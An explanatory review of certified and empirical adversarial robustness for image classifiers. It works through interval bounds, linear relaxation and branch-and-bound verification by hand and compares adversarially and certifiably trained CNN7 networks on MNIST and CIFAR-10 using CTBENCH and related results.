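# Certified and empirical robustness of adversarially trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10

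## Clean, empirical and certified accuracy, and how a verifier works

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly and deliberately to make a neural network misclassify it. The alteration to an image can be too faint for a person to notice, yet make the network label a cat as a truck. Researchers can check a network's resistance to such inputs in two ways. They can run the strongest attacks they know and count the images whose labels don't change, or they can try to prove mathematically that no permitted alteration changes an image's label.

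For many networks these checks give very different results. Adversarial training, which trains a network on images that an attack has already perturbed, produces strong resistance to attacks. But *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) notes that verifiers, the programs that search for proofs, fail to certify the resulting networks in a reasonable time. The rest of this section explains how both can be true of the same network by defining what each check measures and then working through a small verification problem by hand.

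Much of the evidence comes from two small, old datasets. MNIST holds 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as frogs, ships and trucks. In each dataset, 10,000 of the images are for testing.

By convention, a slight alteration is usually defined by the ℓ∞ threat model. Pixel values lie on a scale from 0 to 1, and the attacker may change any or all of them independently, each by at most a fixed radius, ε. The permitted images therefore form a box around the original, with one dimension per pixel value. The box has 784 dimensions on MNIST and 3,072 on CIFAR-10, where each pixel has three colour values.

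*CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024), a benchmark for networks trained to be provably robust, uses the standard radii of 0.1 and 0.3 on MNIST and 2/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 radii are written over 255 because image files store brightness in whole steps from 0 to 255, so 2/255 means two steps. The MNIST radii are far larger, about 76 steps for 0.3, but a person can still read the digits because they are mostly bright strokes on a black background. The radius has to stay below 0.5, because at 0.5 an attacker could turn every image in the dataset into the same uniform grey, and no classifier could label that correctly for all ten digits.

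### Three accuracies and one that nobody can measure

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the network classifies correctly.

Empirical robust accuracy is the share of images the network still classifies correctly after a stated attack has searched the box around each one. The attack needs to be stated because a weak one overstates the network's robustness. A common choice is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly steps in the direction that raises the network's loss and clips the result back into the box. AutoAttack, a fixed set of strong attacks that serves as a common test, is tougher. The attack can vary even within one benchmark. Mao and colleagues run AutoAttack on adversarially trained networks, but on networks trained for certification they combine PGD with a search by the verifier. They judge the two approaches about equally strong, with the combination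 slightly stronger on the networks where they use it.

Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which a verifier proves that the network gives the correct answer everywhere in the box.

What everyone would like to know is a fourth number, the true robust accuracy: the share of test images for which the correct answer really does hold everywhere in the box, whether or not anybody has proved it. The measurable numbers sit on either side of it:

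certified ≤ true robust ≤ empirical robust ≤ clean

The argument applies to each image separately. Every certified image is truly robust, because the verifier has proved that the network classifies every point in the box around the image correctly. Every truly robust image survives any attack that stays inside the box, because the box contains no misclassified input. The box also contains the unmodified image, so an image that the network misclassifies without an attack cannot count as robust.

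None of these implications holds in reverse. An attack tries only a finite number of points, and Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) point out in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that attacks are heuristic and can miss adversarial examples that exist. A verifier can also fail to prove something that is true. In *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness, Li, Xie and Li (2020) describe attacks as over-estimating and verification as under-estimating the same quantity.

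Suppose that 94 of 100 images survive the attack and the verifier certifies 60. The number of images on which the network is robust is then between 60 and 94. A better attack can only lower the upper bound, and a better verifier can only raise the lower bound. If the verifier certifies none, the range is 0 to 94, so the verifier's result adds no information and does not mean that the network is fragile.

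The left-hand inequality assumes that the verifier is sound, meaning that it never certifies an image that has an adversarial example. The methods below are sound in theory, but Li and colleagues cite work showing that floating-point rounding makes some verifiers unsound in practice, and that a malicious network designer can exploit the rounding to fool the verifier.

### What an uncertified image can mean

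An image can lack a certificate either because an adversarial example exists, which makes a proof impossible, or because the verifier lacked the precision or time to prove that the network is safe across the whole box. Certified accuracy counts both cases as failures.

Verification researchers distinguish between proofs, counterexamples and inconclusive results when they compare tools. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a scoring system that gives ten points for proving a property or producing a valid counterexample, none for a timeout or an "unknown", and a penalty of 150 for a wrong answer. When tools disagree, the burden of proof falls on the tool that claims a violation, which is sensible because anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it once. The rules also limit each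 benchmark to six hours, or 3.6 minutes per image for a hundred images.

In the example with 94 and 60, the six images that the network misclassified, with or without an attack, are definitely not robust. The 34 that it classified correctly under attack but the verifier did not certify are undecided. Readers need the empirical accuracy alongside a low certified accuracy to know how many of the uncertified images are proven not robust and how many are undecided.

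### Margins, and the neurons that cause the trouble

Most of the networks are ReLU networks. Each layer takes the numbers from the layer before, multiplies them by weights, adds constants, and passes each result through the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer skips the ReLU and outputs one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

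The margin against a rival class is the score of the correct class minus the score of the rival. With ten classes there are nine margins, and the prediction stays correct throughout the box if all nine remain positive. Verification is therefore a minimisation problem, in which the verifier finds the lowest value of each margin in the box and checks its sign. In *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019) add a layer to the network to compute the margin.

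Ordinary gradient descent can find a low value of the margin, but it can't prove that no lower value exists. Attacks have the same limitation. A verifier instead looks for a provable lower bound on the margin. If that bound is positive, the proof is complete, even if the true minimum is much higher.

The minimum is hard to find because the ReLU has a kink. Suppose a verifier works out that, over a given box of inputs, the number entering a particular ReLU always lies between l and u. If u is at most 0, the neuron outputs zero throughout the box. If l is at least 0, the neuron passes its input through unchanged. In both cases the neuron is linear in its input over the box, so it is easy to handle. The difficulty comes from unstable neurons, those with l < 0 < u, which may be off at some points of the box and on at others. *When to Trust AI* (2023), a survey of the field, uses bounding lines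 to illustrate that approximation error enters only at the unstable neurons.

### One margin, three verifiers

Take a network with a single input x, which may lie anywhere from −1 to 1, and two hidden neurons:

A = ReLU(x + 0.5)

B = ReLU(x − 0.5)

Let the margin be m(x) = 0.1 + A − B.

The margin is easy to plot by hand. Up to x = −0.5, both neurons are off and the margin is 0.1. Between −0.5 and 0.5, only A is on, so the margin rises steadily to 1.1. Beyond 0.5, both are on, their slopes cancel, and the margin stays at 1.1. The true minimum is therefore 0.1, and the answer is safe. A real network has thousands of input dimensions, so a verifier has to reach this conclusion without a plot.

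**Intervals.** The cheapest procedure is interval bound propagation (IBP), which tracks a lowest and a highest value for each neuron, layer by layer. The number entering A ranges from −0.5 to 1.5, so A lies between 0 and 1.5. The number entering B ranges from −1.5 to 0.5, so B lies between 0 and 0.5. To get the lowest possible margin, take the smallest A and the largest B:

m(x) ≥ 0.1 + 0 − 0.5 = −0.4

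That bound is valid, but it is negative, so it gives no certificate. A is zero only when x is at most −0.5, while B reaches 0.5 only when x is 1. The calculation combines these two worst cases, even though no single input can produce both, because an interval gives the range of each neuron's values but not which inputs in the box produce them.

The same rule applies in a full-sized network. For the lower bound, each positive weight multiplies the lowest value of its input and each negative weight multiplies the highest. For the upper bound, this is reversed. Li and colleagues count four matrix-vector products per layer, which is about as much computation as running the network. But on networks with no special training, the bounds are usually too loose to prove anything.

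**Linear relaxation.** A more careful procedure keeps track of x. It encloses each unstable ReLU between straight lines, which can be added and subtracted without losing the connection to the input. For an input v between l and u, the upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph:

ReLU(v) ≤ u(v − l) / (u − l)

For B, with l = −1.5 and u = 0.5, this works out as 0.25(x + 1). From below, two lines hold for any ReLU: it is never less than 0 and never less than its own input. Applied to A, they give A ≥ 0 and A ≥ x + 0.5. Put together:

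m(x) ≥ 0.1 + max(0, x + 0.5) − 0.25(x + 1)

The right-hand side is lowest at x = −0.5, where it equals 0.1 + 0 − 0.125 = −0.025. This is far better than −0.4, but the check still fails because the bound is negative. At x = −0.5 the true value of B is zero, but the line's upper bound on it is 0.125, and this gap exceeds the margin of 0.1.

The calculation kept both lower lines for A, which Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, call the triangle relaxation. The number of constraints this generates can grow exponentially with network depth, so faster verifiers keep a single lower line through the origin, with a slope between 0 and 1. In the example, slopes 0 and 1 both give −0.4, which is no better than interval bounds. Slope 0.25 makes the terms in x cancel and recovers −0.025. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation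 Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) treats the slope as a quantity to optimise for each neuron. But no slope does better than −0.025 on this margin, so tuning the slope alone won't produce the certificate.

Linear bounds on each ReLU are sometimes enough to prove a property. Bunel and colleagues use a toy network whose output is −ReLU(s) − ReLU(−s), where s is the sum of two inputs and ranges from −4 to 4. The task is to prove that the output stays above −5. Interval bounds allow both ReLUs to equal 4 at once, so they give a lower bound of −8, which is too low for the proof. The linear upper bounds on the two ReLUs are 0.5(s + 4) and 0.5(4 − s), which always sum to 4. The output is therefore at least −4, which is its true minimum and proves the property.

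If the lines don't give a tight enough bound, the remaining option is **branch and bound**, which splits the problem into cases. Here the verifier splits the range at x = 0.5, where B switches on.

For x between −1 and 0.5, B is zero, so the margin is 0.1 + A. Since A is never negative, the margin is at least 0.1.

For x between 0.5 and 1, both neurons are on. The margin is 0.1 + (x + 0.5) − (x − 0.5) = 1.1.

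The margin is positive in each case, and together the cases cover every input, so the verifier can certify a margin of at least 0.1, which is the exact minimum. The split worked because it made B stable in each half, and a stable neuron needs no approximating line.

Images have hundreds or thousands of inputs, too many to split the input range this way, so verifiers generally split on neurons instead. They pick an unstable neuron, consider the case where it is off and the case where it is on, and bound the margin again in each. A case with a positive lower bound is finished. If the verifier finds a point with a margin of zero or less, that point is a counterexample and the search ends. Any other case is split again. Kaulen and colleagues list α,β-CROWN, which took first place in the 2025 competition, as a combination of branch and bound with linear bounds whose slopes are tuned by gradient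 ascent, with much of the computation running on graphics processors.

A poor early choice of which neuron to split can multiply the verifier's later work. If the verifier had split on A instead, at x = −0.5, the linear relaxation would still have finished the proof, but intervals would not have. In the case where A is on, intervals again allow A = 0 together with B = 0.5 and return −0.4, so the verifier would need another split.

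There is one more thing to get from this little margin, and it matters a good deal for what follows. The identical function can come from a different network:

m(x) = 1.1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x + 0.5))

This has the same value as before at every x. With interval arithmetic, the inner ReLU lies between 0 and 1.5, so the input to the outer one lies between −0.5 and 1, the outer ReLU lies between 0 and 1, and the margin lies between 0.1 and 1.1. These bounds on the margin are exact, even though intervals are the crudest method available and we did no splitting. Baader and colleagues prove that this construction gives exact bounds for step-shaped functions in general, because one ReLU cuts off everything below the step and the next cuts off everything above it. Both networks are equally robust and no attack could distinguish them, but only this one is easy to certify. Certified training, which puts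 provable bounds into the training loss, in effect searches for weights that make a network easy to certify.

### Complete verifiers and their cost

An incomplete verifier can prove some true claims of robustness and must answer "unknown" on others. Intervals and linear relaxation are incomplete, as the example showed. A complete verifier, in the definition that *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) uses, can prove every property that actually holds. Branch and bound is complete for ReLU networks: if it splits every unstable neuron, each remaining case contains only linear constraints, and a standard linear program gives the exact minimum. (Randomized smoothing offers a different kind of certificate, one that holds only with high probability.)

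A complete verifier is guaranteed to reach a decision only if it has unlimited time. With a limit of a thousand seconds per image, it can time out and return "unknown", which leaves the image's robustness undecided, just as it would from any other verifier.

Researchers have tried to achieve completeness without splitting by using better approximations. Multi-neuron relaxations bound several neurons of a layer jointly, which rules out some of the impossible combinations that single-neuron bounds allow. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) shows that even the tightest relaxation that treats a network one layer at a time is incomplete, however many neurons of the layer it considers together, and that for any given error there is a network on which it is off by at least that much. Baader and colleagues prove that even for a function as simple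 as the maximum of two inputs, no finite ReLU network can represent it in a way that makes the triangle relaxation exact on every box.

Complete verifiers therefore split unstable neurons into cases, which can take a lot of computation. An unstable neuron can be on or off, so each one the verifier has to split can double the number of cases. The example had two unstable neurons and needed two cases, but twenty can mean about a million cases, and sixty about a billion billion. In *Reluplex*, an early and influential verifier, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) put the worst case for n ReLUs at 2^n sub-problems for a solver that simply enumerates them. A larger radius widens the box and the range at each neuron, so more ranges straddle zero and there are more neurons to split. The same network on the same image may therefore be easy to verify at a small radius and infeasible to verify at a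 larger one.

Even a cleverer algorithm probably can't avoid the doubling in general. Searching for a counterexample means deciding whether a ReLU network has an input and output that satisfy given linear constraints, and Katz and colleagues argued that this problem is NP-complete. Nobody has found an algorithm that is always fast for any NP-complete problem, and a fast algorithm for one would give fast algorithms for all of them. Sälzer and Lange (2022) found flaws in the original proof and repaired them in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, so the conclusion stands.

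The proof builds a logic puzzle called 3-SAT out of ReLUs. The puzzle gives a list of clauses, each of the form "a or b or c", and solving it means finding true-or-false values that satisfy all of them. If true is 1 and false is 0, the expression 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) equals 1 when at least one of a, b and c is 1, and 0 otherwise, so it computes "or". The expression 1 − a computes "not". The clause outputs add up to the number of clauses only if every clause holds.

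A network accepts any real number as input, so the construction also has to force the inputs to be exactly 0 or 1. The original proof was wrong because its gadget for this also allowed values in between. Sälzer and Lange replace it with ReLU(½ − a) + ReLU(a − ½) − ½, which is zero only at 0 and 1. A program that could always tell quickly whether such a network can reach a given output would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly. Sälzer and Lange also show that the problem remains hard with one hidden layer and one output, so the hardness doesn't depend on depth.

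Their repair of the other half of the proof shows that the difficulty lies entirely in choosing which ReLUs are on and which are off. Once every ReLU's state is fixed, the remaining problem is a linear program, which a computer can solve in polynomial time.

Approximate verification is also hard. Li and colleagues cite a result that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time verifier can guarantee to certify even a fixed fraction of the radius that a complete verifier could. They report that, in practice, the tightest single-neuron linear relaxation typically certifies radii 1.5 to 5 times smaller than complete verification does, and that solving it for one image on a typical CIFAR-10 network takes several hours to several days.

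All of this describes the worst case, and a particular trained network may be much easier to verify. In the two-neuron example, a single split was enough because B can't be on while A is off, which rules out one of the four on-or-off patterns. Katz and colleagues likewise found that many ReLUs never needed splitting when they proved properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each. The size of network a complete verifier can handle depends heavily on how the network was trained. According to Li and colleagues, complete verifiers can handle around 100,000 neurons within several minutes if the training favoured certification, but only around 10,000 neurons and roughly six layers if it didn't.

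## One network design trained by standard, adversarial and certified methods

The effect of the training method shows most clearly when the network's design stays fixed. Papers on certified training mostly compare methods on CNN7, a seven-layer convolutional network with more than 10 million weights. In CTBENCH, Mao and colleagues trained CNN7 with two adversarial and six certified methods, and tuned each method's settings separately.

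The two adversarial methods are PGD training, which trains the network on perturbed images that a PGD attack finds as training proceeds, and EDAC, a newer variant that improves robustness on images outside the training set. Among the certified methods, IBP training uses a loss based only on interval bounds, while TAPS, SABR and MTL-IBP combine interval bounds with an attack. To verify the networks, Mao and colleagues tried interval bounds first, then a linear relaxation. They ran MN-BaB, a branch-and-bound verifier, for up to 1,000 seconds on each image that was still uncertified.

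The table gives percentages of each dataset's 10,000 test images. The last row at each radius shows the method with the highest certified accuracy. For standard training, Mao and colleagues report only clean accuracy.

| Dataset and radius | Training | Clean | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Standard | 99.50 | – | – |
| MNIST, 0.1 | PGD | 99.47 | 98.97 | ≈ 0 |
| | EDAC | 99.58 | 98.95 | ≈ 0 |
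| | IBP | 98.87 | 98.27 | 98.26 |
| | TAPS | 99.16 | 98.58 | 98.52 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | PGD | 99.43 | 93.83 | ≈ 0 |
| | EDAC | 99.51 | 95.02 | ≈ 0 |
| | IBP | 98.54 | 94.30 | 93.80 |
| | TAPS | 98.56 | 94.66 | 93.95 |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 91.27 | – | – |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | PGD | 88.67 | 72.41 | ≈ 0 |
| | EDAC | 89.18 | 72.42 | ≈ 0 |
| | IBP | 67.49 | 56.10 | 55.99 |
| | MTL-IBP | 78.82 | 67.69 | 64.41 |
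| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD | 78.71 | 35.93 | ≈ 0 |
| | EDAC | 78.95 | 42.48 | ≈ 0 |
| | IBP | 48.51 | 35.48 | 35.28 |
| | MTL-IBP | 54.28 | 36.02 | 35.41 |

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the PGD-trained network is more accurate than the MTL-IBP network by about ten percentage points on clean images and about five under attack. The verifier certifies almost none of the PGD-trained network's answers, compared with 64.41% for MTL-IBP. About 72% of images remain undecided for the PGD-trained network and about 3% for MTL-IBP. With IBP training on MNIST at 0.1, one image out of 10,000 remains undecided.

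The loss in clean accuracy varies a lot. On MNIST at 0.1, TAPS is a third of a point below standard training. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, MTL-IBP is 24 points below even the PGD-trained network.

The ranking of certified methods is less certain than it appears in the table. When Mao and colleagues repeated the 8/255 runs with three random seeds, STAPS, a combination of TAPS and SABR, averaged 35.32% certified and MTL-IBP 35.23%, with standard deviations of about 0.2 points. De Palma also notes that researchers in this area, including the CTBENCH team, tune their settings directly on the evaluation images, which probably inflates the results slightly. But the gap of 35 to 98 points between adversarial and certified training is far too large for either problem to explain. Newer methods have brought only small gains. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del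 Rincón and Sharma, 2026) raises the best certified accuracy on CNN7 at each of these radii, but by at most 0.7 points.

### What "about zero" rests on

Each "≈ 0" in the table is based on ten images. Mao and colleagues ran the verifier on the first ten test images for each adversarially trained network, and it proved robustness for none of the images within 1,000 seconds each.

They stopped at ten because of the computing time. The PGD-trained network at 2/255 still classifies 7,241 images correctly under attack, and letting the verifier time out on all of them would take 84 days on one machine. Certifying the MTL-IBP network on the whole test set took about three days.

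A verifier's failure to certify any of ten images rules out a certified accuracy near 64%, but not one of 10%. A verifier that could certify 10% of all images would still certify none of ten randomly chosen ones about 35% of the time.

Melis and colleagues report the same "≈ 0" for adversarially trained CNN7 networks, again from ten images at 1,000 seconds each. In four of their five settings, the network's clean accuracy and accuracy under attack match the CTBENCH figures to two decimal places. These are probably the same networks, so the result is weaker confirmation than it seems. Only the network at 8/255 is clearly different.

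De Palma ran a much larger check. He trained CNN7 networks adversarially as "teachers" for certified "students", which learn to imitate the teacher's internal activations while training on provable bounds. He then ran a branch-and-bound verifier on teacher and student for the first 500 test images, with up to 600 seconds per image. Besides CIFAR-10, he used TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, and a version of the 1,000-class ImageNet with images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels.

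| Dataset and radius | Network | Clean | Under attack | Certified (first 500 images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Teacher | 88.23 | 73.26 | 1.2 |
| | Student | 81.55 | 70.71 | 64.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Teacher | 78.16 | 41.62 | 0.0 |
| | Student | 55.13 | 36.80 | 35.8 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Teacher | 47.18 | 34.17 | 17.4 |
| | Student | 43.78 | 32.30 | 32.6 |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | Teacher | 40.30 | 25.34 | 0.0 |
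| | Student | 28.17 | 17.87 | 5.6 |

On CIFAR-10, the teachers' results confirm the CTBENCH result with fifty times as many images. The 1.2% certified at 2/255 is six images out of 500. At 8/255 the verifier certified none of the 500. If it could certify at least 1% of images, the probability of this would be below 1%.

De Palma's teacher networks also help to rule out differences in starting weights as an explanation for some of the gap. In CTBENCH, the adversarial networks started from ordinary random weights, while the certified ones started from weights scaled to keep interval bounds from growing too large. De Palma gave his teachers the same kind of scaled starting weights as his students, and the teachers were still almost impossible to certify on CIFAR-10.

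The certified column covers 500 images and the other two columns cover the full test set, so the difference between a certified figure and either of the others is unreliable. For example, the TinyImageNet student's certified accuracy of 32.6% is higher than its accuracy under attack of 32.30%, which would be impossible if both were measured on the same images. The first 500 TinyImageNet images are evidently easier than average, because De Palma's students reach only 27.61% certified accuracy on the full set. On ImageNet64 the first 500 images are harder than average, with 5.6% certified accuracy compared with 14.12% on the full set. On CIFAR-10 the certified accuracies on the first 500 images and the full set agree to within a percentage point.

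The 17.4% on TinyImageNet is the one real exception. The verifier certified 87 images on a network that never trained on provable bounds. De Palma doesn't isolate the reason. The radius is half the smaller CIFAR-10 radius, which tends to leave fewer neurons unstable. The teacher also trained for longer, with a penalty on large weights five times as strong as at 2/255, and smaller weights give narrower bounds. CTBENCH reports "≈ 0" for PGD training on this dataset too, but the two results are compatible because, at a true rate of 17.4%, ten images in a row would fail about 15% of the time.

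Certified accuracy near zero can also be due entirely to the choice of verifier. On the MTL-IBP network at 2/255, Mao and colleagues found that interval bounds alone certify 0.62% of images, a linear relaxation certifies 23.31%, and MN-BaB certifies 64.41%. With interval bounds alone, this network would have seemed as hard to certify as the PGD-trained one.

The best verifiers now agree closely on networks from certified training. Mao and colleagues compared MN-BaB with OVAL, the framework De Palma used, on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Both certified the same 6,436 images, neither certified 3,549, and they disagreed on only 15. A different verifier of the same kind would therefore barely change the certified figures for these networks. It is unknown whether this also holds for the adversarially trained networks, because nearly all the verification attempts on them end in a timeout.

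### Standard training and real failures

For standard training under attack, we have to rely on results from older networks. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) trained convolutional networks on unmodified images and attacked them using PGD with 200 steps and ten random restarts.

Their CIFAR-10 network classified 83.34% of clean images correctly. Under attack, its accuracy fell to 12.76% at 2/255 and to zero at 8/255. Certified accuracy cannot exceed accuracy under attack, so a certified accuracy near zero is mostly or entirely due to these networks' lack of robustness.

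The standard MNIST network classified 99.35% of clean digits correctly. Under attack, its accuracy was 72.28% at a radius of 0.1, but only 0.43% at 0.2 and 0.37% at 0.3. Gowal and colleagues tried to verify the network with an exact solver, allowing ten minutes per image and using a linear relaxation when time ran out, but they couldn't improve on the trivial bound of 100% error. Most of its images are therefore undecided at 0.1, as they are for an adversarially trained network.

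Some of those undecided images may well be unsafe. Gowal and colleagues show a handwritten eight that a small, seemingly robust network still classified as an eight after the same PGD attack at radius 0.1. An exhaustive search then found a perturbation within that radius that made the network classify the image as a two.

These networks are smaller or older than the ones in CTBENCH, and PGD alone is a weaker attack than AutoAttack, so the shares of images that survive it are, if anything, too high. This strengthens the contrast on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where the attack defeats 87% of the standard network's images but only 28% of the PGD-trained CNN7's, although both networks have a certified accuracy of about zero. The contrast is weaker at 8/255, where the attack also defeats 64% of the PGD-trained network's images and leaves 36% undecided.

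### Counting unstable neurons

Branch and bound works by splitting unstable neurons, and adversarial training might leave more of them. Mao and colleagues tested this by sampling, since an exact count is intractable. They drew 50 random perturbations around each test image and counted the ReLUs that were on for some and off for others. They drew the noise from a normal distribution and clipped it at the edges of the box, which puts about a third of the pixel changes at their maximum size.

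Standard training left the most unstable neurons on both datasets. Adversarial training greatly reduced the number, and certified training reduced it further at the radius used in training. On MNIST at radius 0.1, the IBP-trained network had about a third as many unstable neurons as the EDAC-trained one. The difference in the verifier's work can be more than threefold, because each extra split can double it.

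Sampling can only undercount unstable neurons, however, because 50 random perturbations will miss some that switch elsewhere in the box. A verifier can overcount them, because it must treat a neuron as unstable whenever its bounds can't rule out a switch, even if no input in the box causes one. Mao and colleagues give both counts, as percentages of all neurons, for the certified methods on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. In the table, CROWN-IBP adds a linear relaxation to interval bounds, and the undecided column is accuracy under attack minus certified accuracy.

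| Training | Unstable, sampled | Unstable, by interval bounds | Certified | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.97 | 1.26 | 55.99 | 0.11 |
| CROWN-IBP | 1.16 | 1.69 | 57.11 | 0.17 |
| TAPS | 1.00 | 1.68 | 61.27 | 1.35 |
| SABR | 1.37 | 2.82 | 63.61 | 1.95 |
| STAPS | 1.32 | 2.64 | 64.21 | 1.88 |
| MTL-IBP | 1.53 | 3.42 | 64.41 | 3.28 |

Even these small percentages can amount to thousands of ReLUs. The largest network that Gowal and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, which also has seven layers, contains about 230,000 ReLUs, and 1% of that is 2,300. Verification can still be feasible because the verifier stops splitting once every margin is provably positive, and on these networks the bounds are often good enough after few or no splits.

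The IBP network has the fewest unstable neurons of the six but also the lowest certified accuracy, while the MTL-IBP network has the most of both. The undecided share rises with instability, from 0.11% to 3.28%, as expected if unstable neurons make proofs harder. But the MTL-IBP network's clean accuracy is 11 points higher than the IBP network's, so the verifier has many more correctly classified images to certify, which more than makes up for the extra failures.

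Mao and colleagues don't give the interval-based count for PGD or EDAC, so for these adversarially trained networks, the number of neurons that a verifier has to treat as unstable could exceed the sampled number by a much wider margin. The sampled counts support the idea that instability is partly why these networks are hard to verify, but they can't show how much of the gap it accounts for.

### Certified networks under attack

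Certified networks are somewhat less resistant to attack than the PGD-trained network at the smaller radii, but at the larger radii Mao and colleagues found some that match or beat it. They suggest that a network with fewer unstable neurons has a smoother loss, which makes it easier for an attack during training to find a perturbation close to the worst case.

The evidence at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 is thin. SABR reaches 36.11% accuracy under attack and PGD training 35.93%, a difference of 18 images in 10,000, while EDAC reaches 42.48%. The PGD-trained network also looks weak. De Palma's adversarially trained teacher, with the same design, reaches 41.62%, and the one that Melis and colleagues used reaches 41.99%. Every certified method in CTBENCH scores more than five points below both. In 2018, Gowal and colleagues similarly found that their IBP-trained network beat their own adversarially trained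 one at this radius. They cautioned that the result held only for the network sizes they had tried, since the best published adversarially trained network did far better.

On MNIST at 0.3, all six certified methods beat PGD training under attack, although EDAC beats all of them. The verifier proved that the TAPS network is robust on 93.95% of test images, while the PGD-trained network can be robust on at most the 93.83% that survived AutoAttack. No future attack or verifier can therefore reverse the order of these two networks, but the margin is only 12 images, and another training run might reverse it.

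## Madry's adversarial training on MNIST under exact verification

PGD training comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), who set it out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Standard training looks for weights θ that give a low average loss on the training images. Mądry and colleagues replaced each image's loss with the highest loss anywhere in the box around it:

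min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, δ is a perturbation that changes no pixel by more than ε, and E is the average over images. The attacker chooses δ to maximize the loss on each image, and the trainer chooses the network's weights to minimize the average of these maximum losses.

The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. When the loss is below ln 2, about 0.69, the correct class has more than half the probability, so the network's answer is right. An inner maximum below ln 2 therefore rules out every adversarial example in the box. But finding the exact maximum is as hard as verification and far too slow to repeat for every image at every training step, so Mądry and colleagues estimated it with an attack.

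### Projected gradient descent, step by step

PGD starts from a random point in the box and repeats one update:

next x = clip( x + α · sign(gradient of the loss at x) )

The gradient has one number per pixel, and its sign gives the direction in which changing that pixel raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses only the sign, so each pixel with a non-zero gradient moves up or down by the step size α. PGD then clips each pixel to stay within the allowed radius of its original value, which is the "projection" in the name. If a pixel started at 0.5 and the radius is 0.3, its value must stay between 0.2 and 0.8, so a step to 0.805 ends at 0.8.

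On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used 40 attack steps of 0.01 at radius 0.3, so a pixel can move up to 0.4, enough to reach either end of its allowed range from the middle. On CIFAR-10, they used 7 steps of 2/255 at radius 8/255. After the last step, they updated the weights on the perturbed image as if it were an ordinary training image. They ran the attack once per image on each pass through the data because the next pass would start from a new random point.

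Danskin's theorem is the justification for training on the perturbed image. It shows that the gradient computed at the exact worst perturbation gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. The theorem doesn't strictly apply here, since ReLUs are not differentiable at zero and PGD may stop at a local maximum, so the evidence that the method works is experimental. The loss on perturbed images fell steadily during training. When Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images, it ended at widely separated points with very similar losses. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, but acknowledged that isolated maxima with higher loss could exist.

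The attack used in training has to be strong. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of size ε. A CIFAR-10 network trained on FGSM images correctly classified 95.1% of such images but 0.0% of images perturbed with PGD.

Adversarial training also needs a large network. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues began with a network whose convolutional layers had two and four filters, and kept doubling its size. The small networks could learn to classify digits with standard training, but with PGD training they gave the same answer for every image. On CIFAR-10, making a PGD-trained residual network ten times wider raised its clean accuracy from 79.4% to 87.3%, and its accuracy under a 20-step attack from 43.7% to 45.8%. With standard training, the wide network reached 95.2% on clean images and 3.5% under the same attack.

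Madry's adversarially trained MNIST network classified 98.8% of clean digits correctly. Its accuracy fell to 93.2% under one run of 40-step PGD and to 89.3% under 100 steps with 20 random restarts. Accuracy was 95.7% when the attacker could only prepare images on a separately trained copy. A network with the same design but standard training classified 99.2% of clean digits correctly and 6.4% under a single-step attack.

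Adversarial training has also held up against stronger attacks than the ones it trains on. The PGD-trained CNN7 in CTBENCH withstood AutoAttack on most MNIST images even at a perturbation radius of 0.3. On CIFAR-10, larger adversarially trained networks have raised robust accuracy well beyond the original 45.8%. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists one from 2020 with 65.87% robust accuracy under the strongest evaluation recorded for it. Exact verifiers produced the most damaging results for PGD as a measure of robustness by finding adversarial examples that it had missed.

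### Why lowering the attack's loss doesn't tighten a proof

PGD returns the loss at one point in the box, which is a lower bound on the worst loss in the box. Proving robustness requires an upper bound. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) use this difference to divide robust training into adversarial training, which minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and certified training, which minimises an upper bound.

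attack's loss ≤ worst loss in the box ≤ loss from provable bounds

Lowering the left-hand number does not directly change the right-hand one, as the two small networks from the first section show. Both compute the same margin m(x). With two classes, the cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)), so the minimum margin of 0.1 gives a worst-case loss of 0.644, just under the 0.69 below which the answer must be correct. PGD can reach this loss if it starts below x = 0.5. If it starts above 0.5, the margin is flat and the gradient is zero, so the attack stays at its starting point and returns a loss of 0.287.

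Interval bounds give a loss of 0.913 for the first network, which is too high to prove robustness, and 0.644 for the second, which is low enough to prove it. PGD from any given start finds the same loss for both networks, so adversarial training does not favor the one that is easy to certify.

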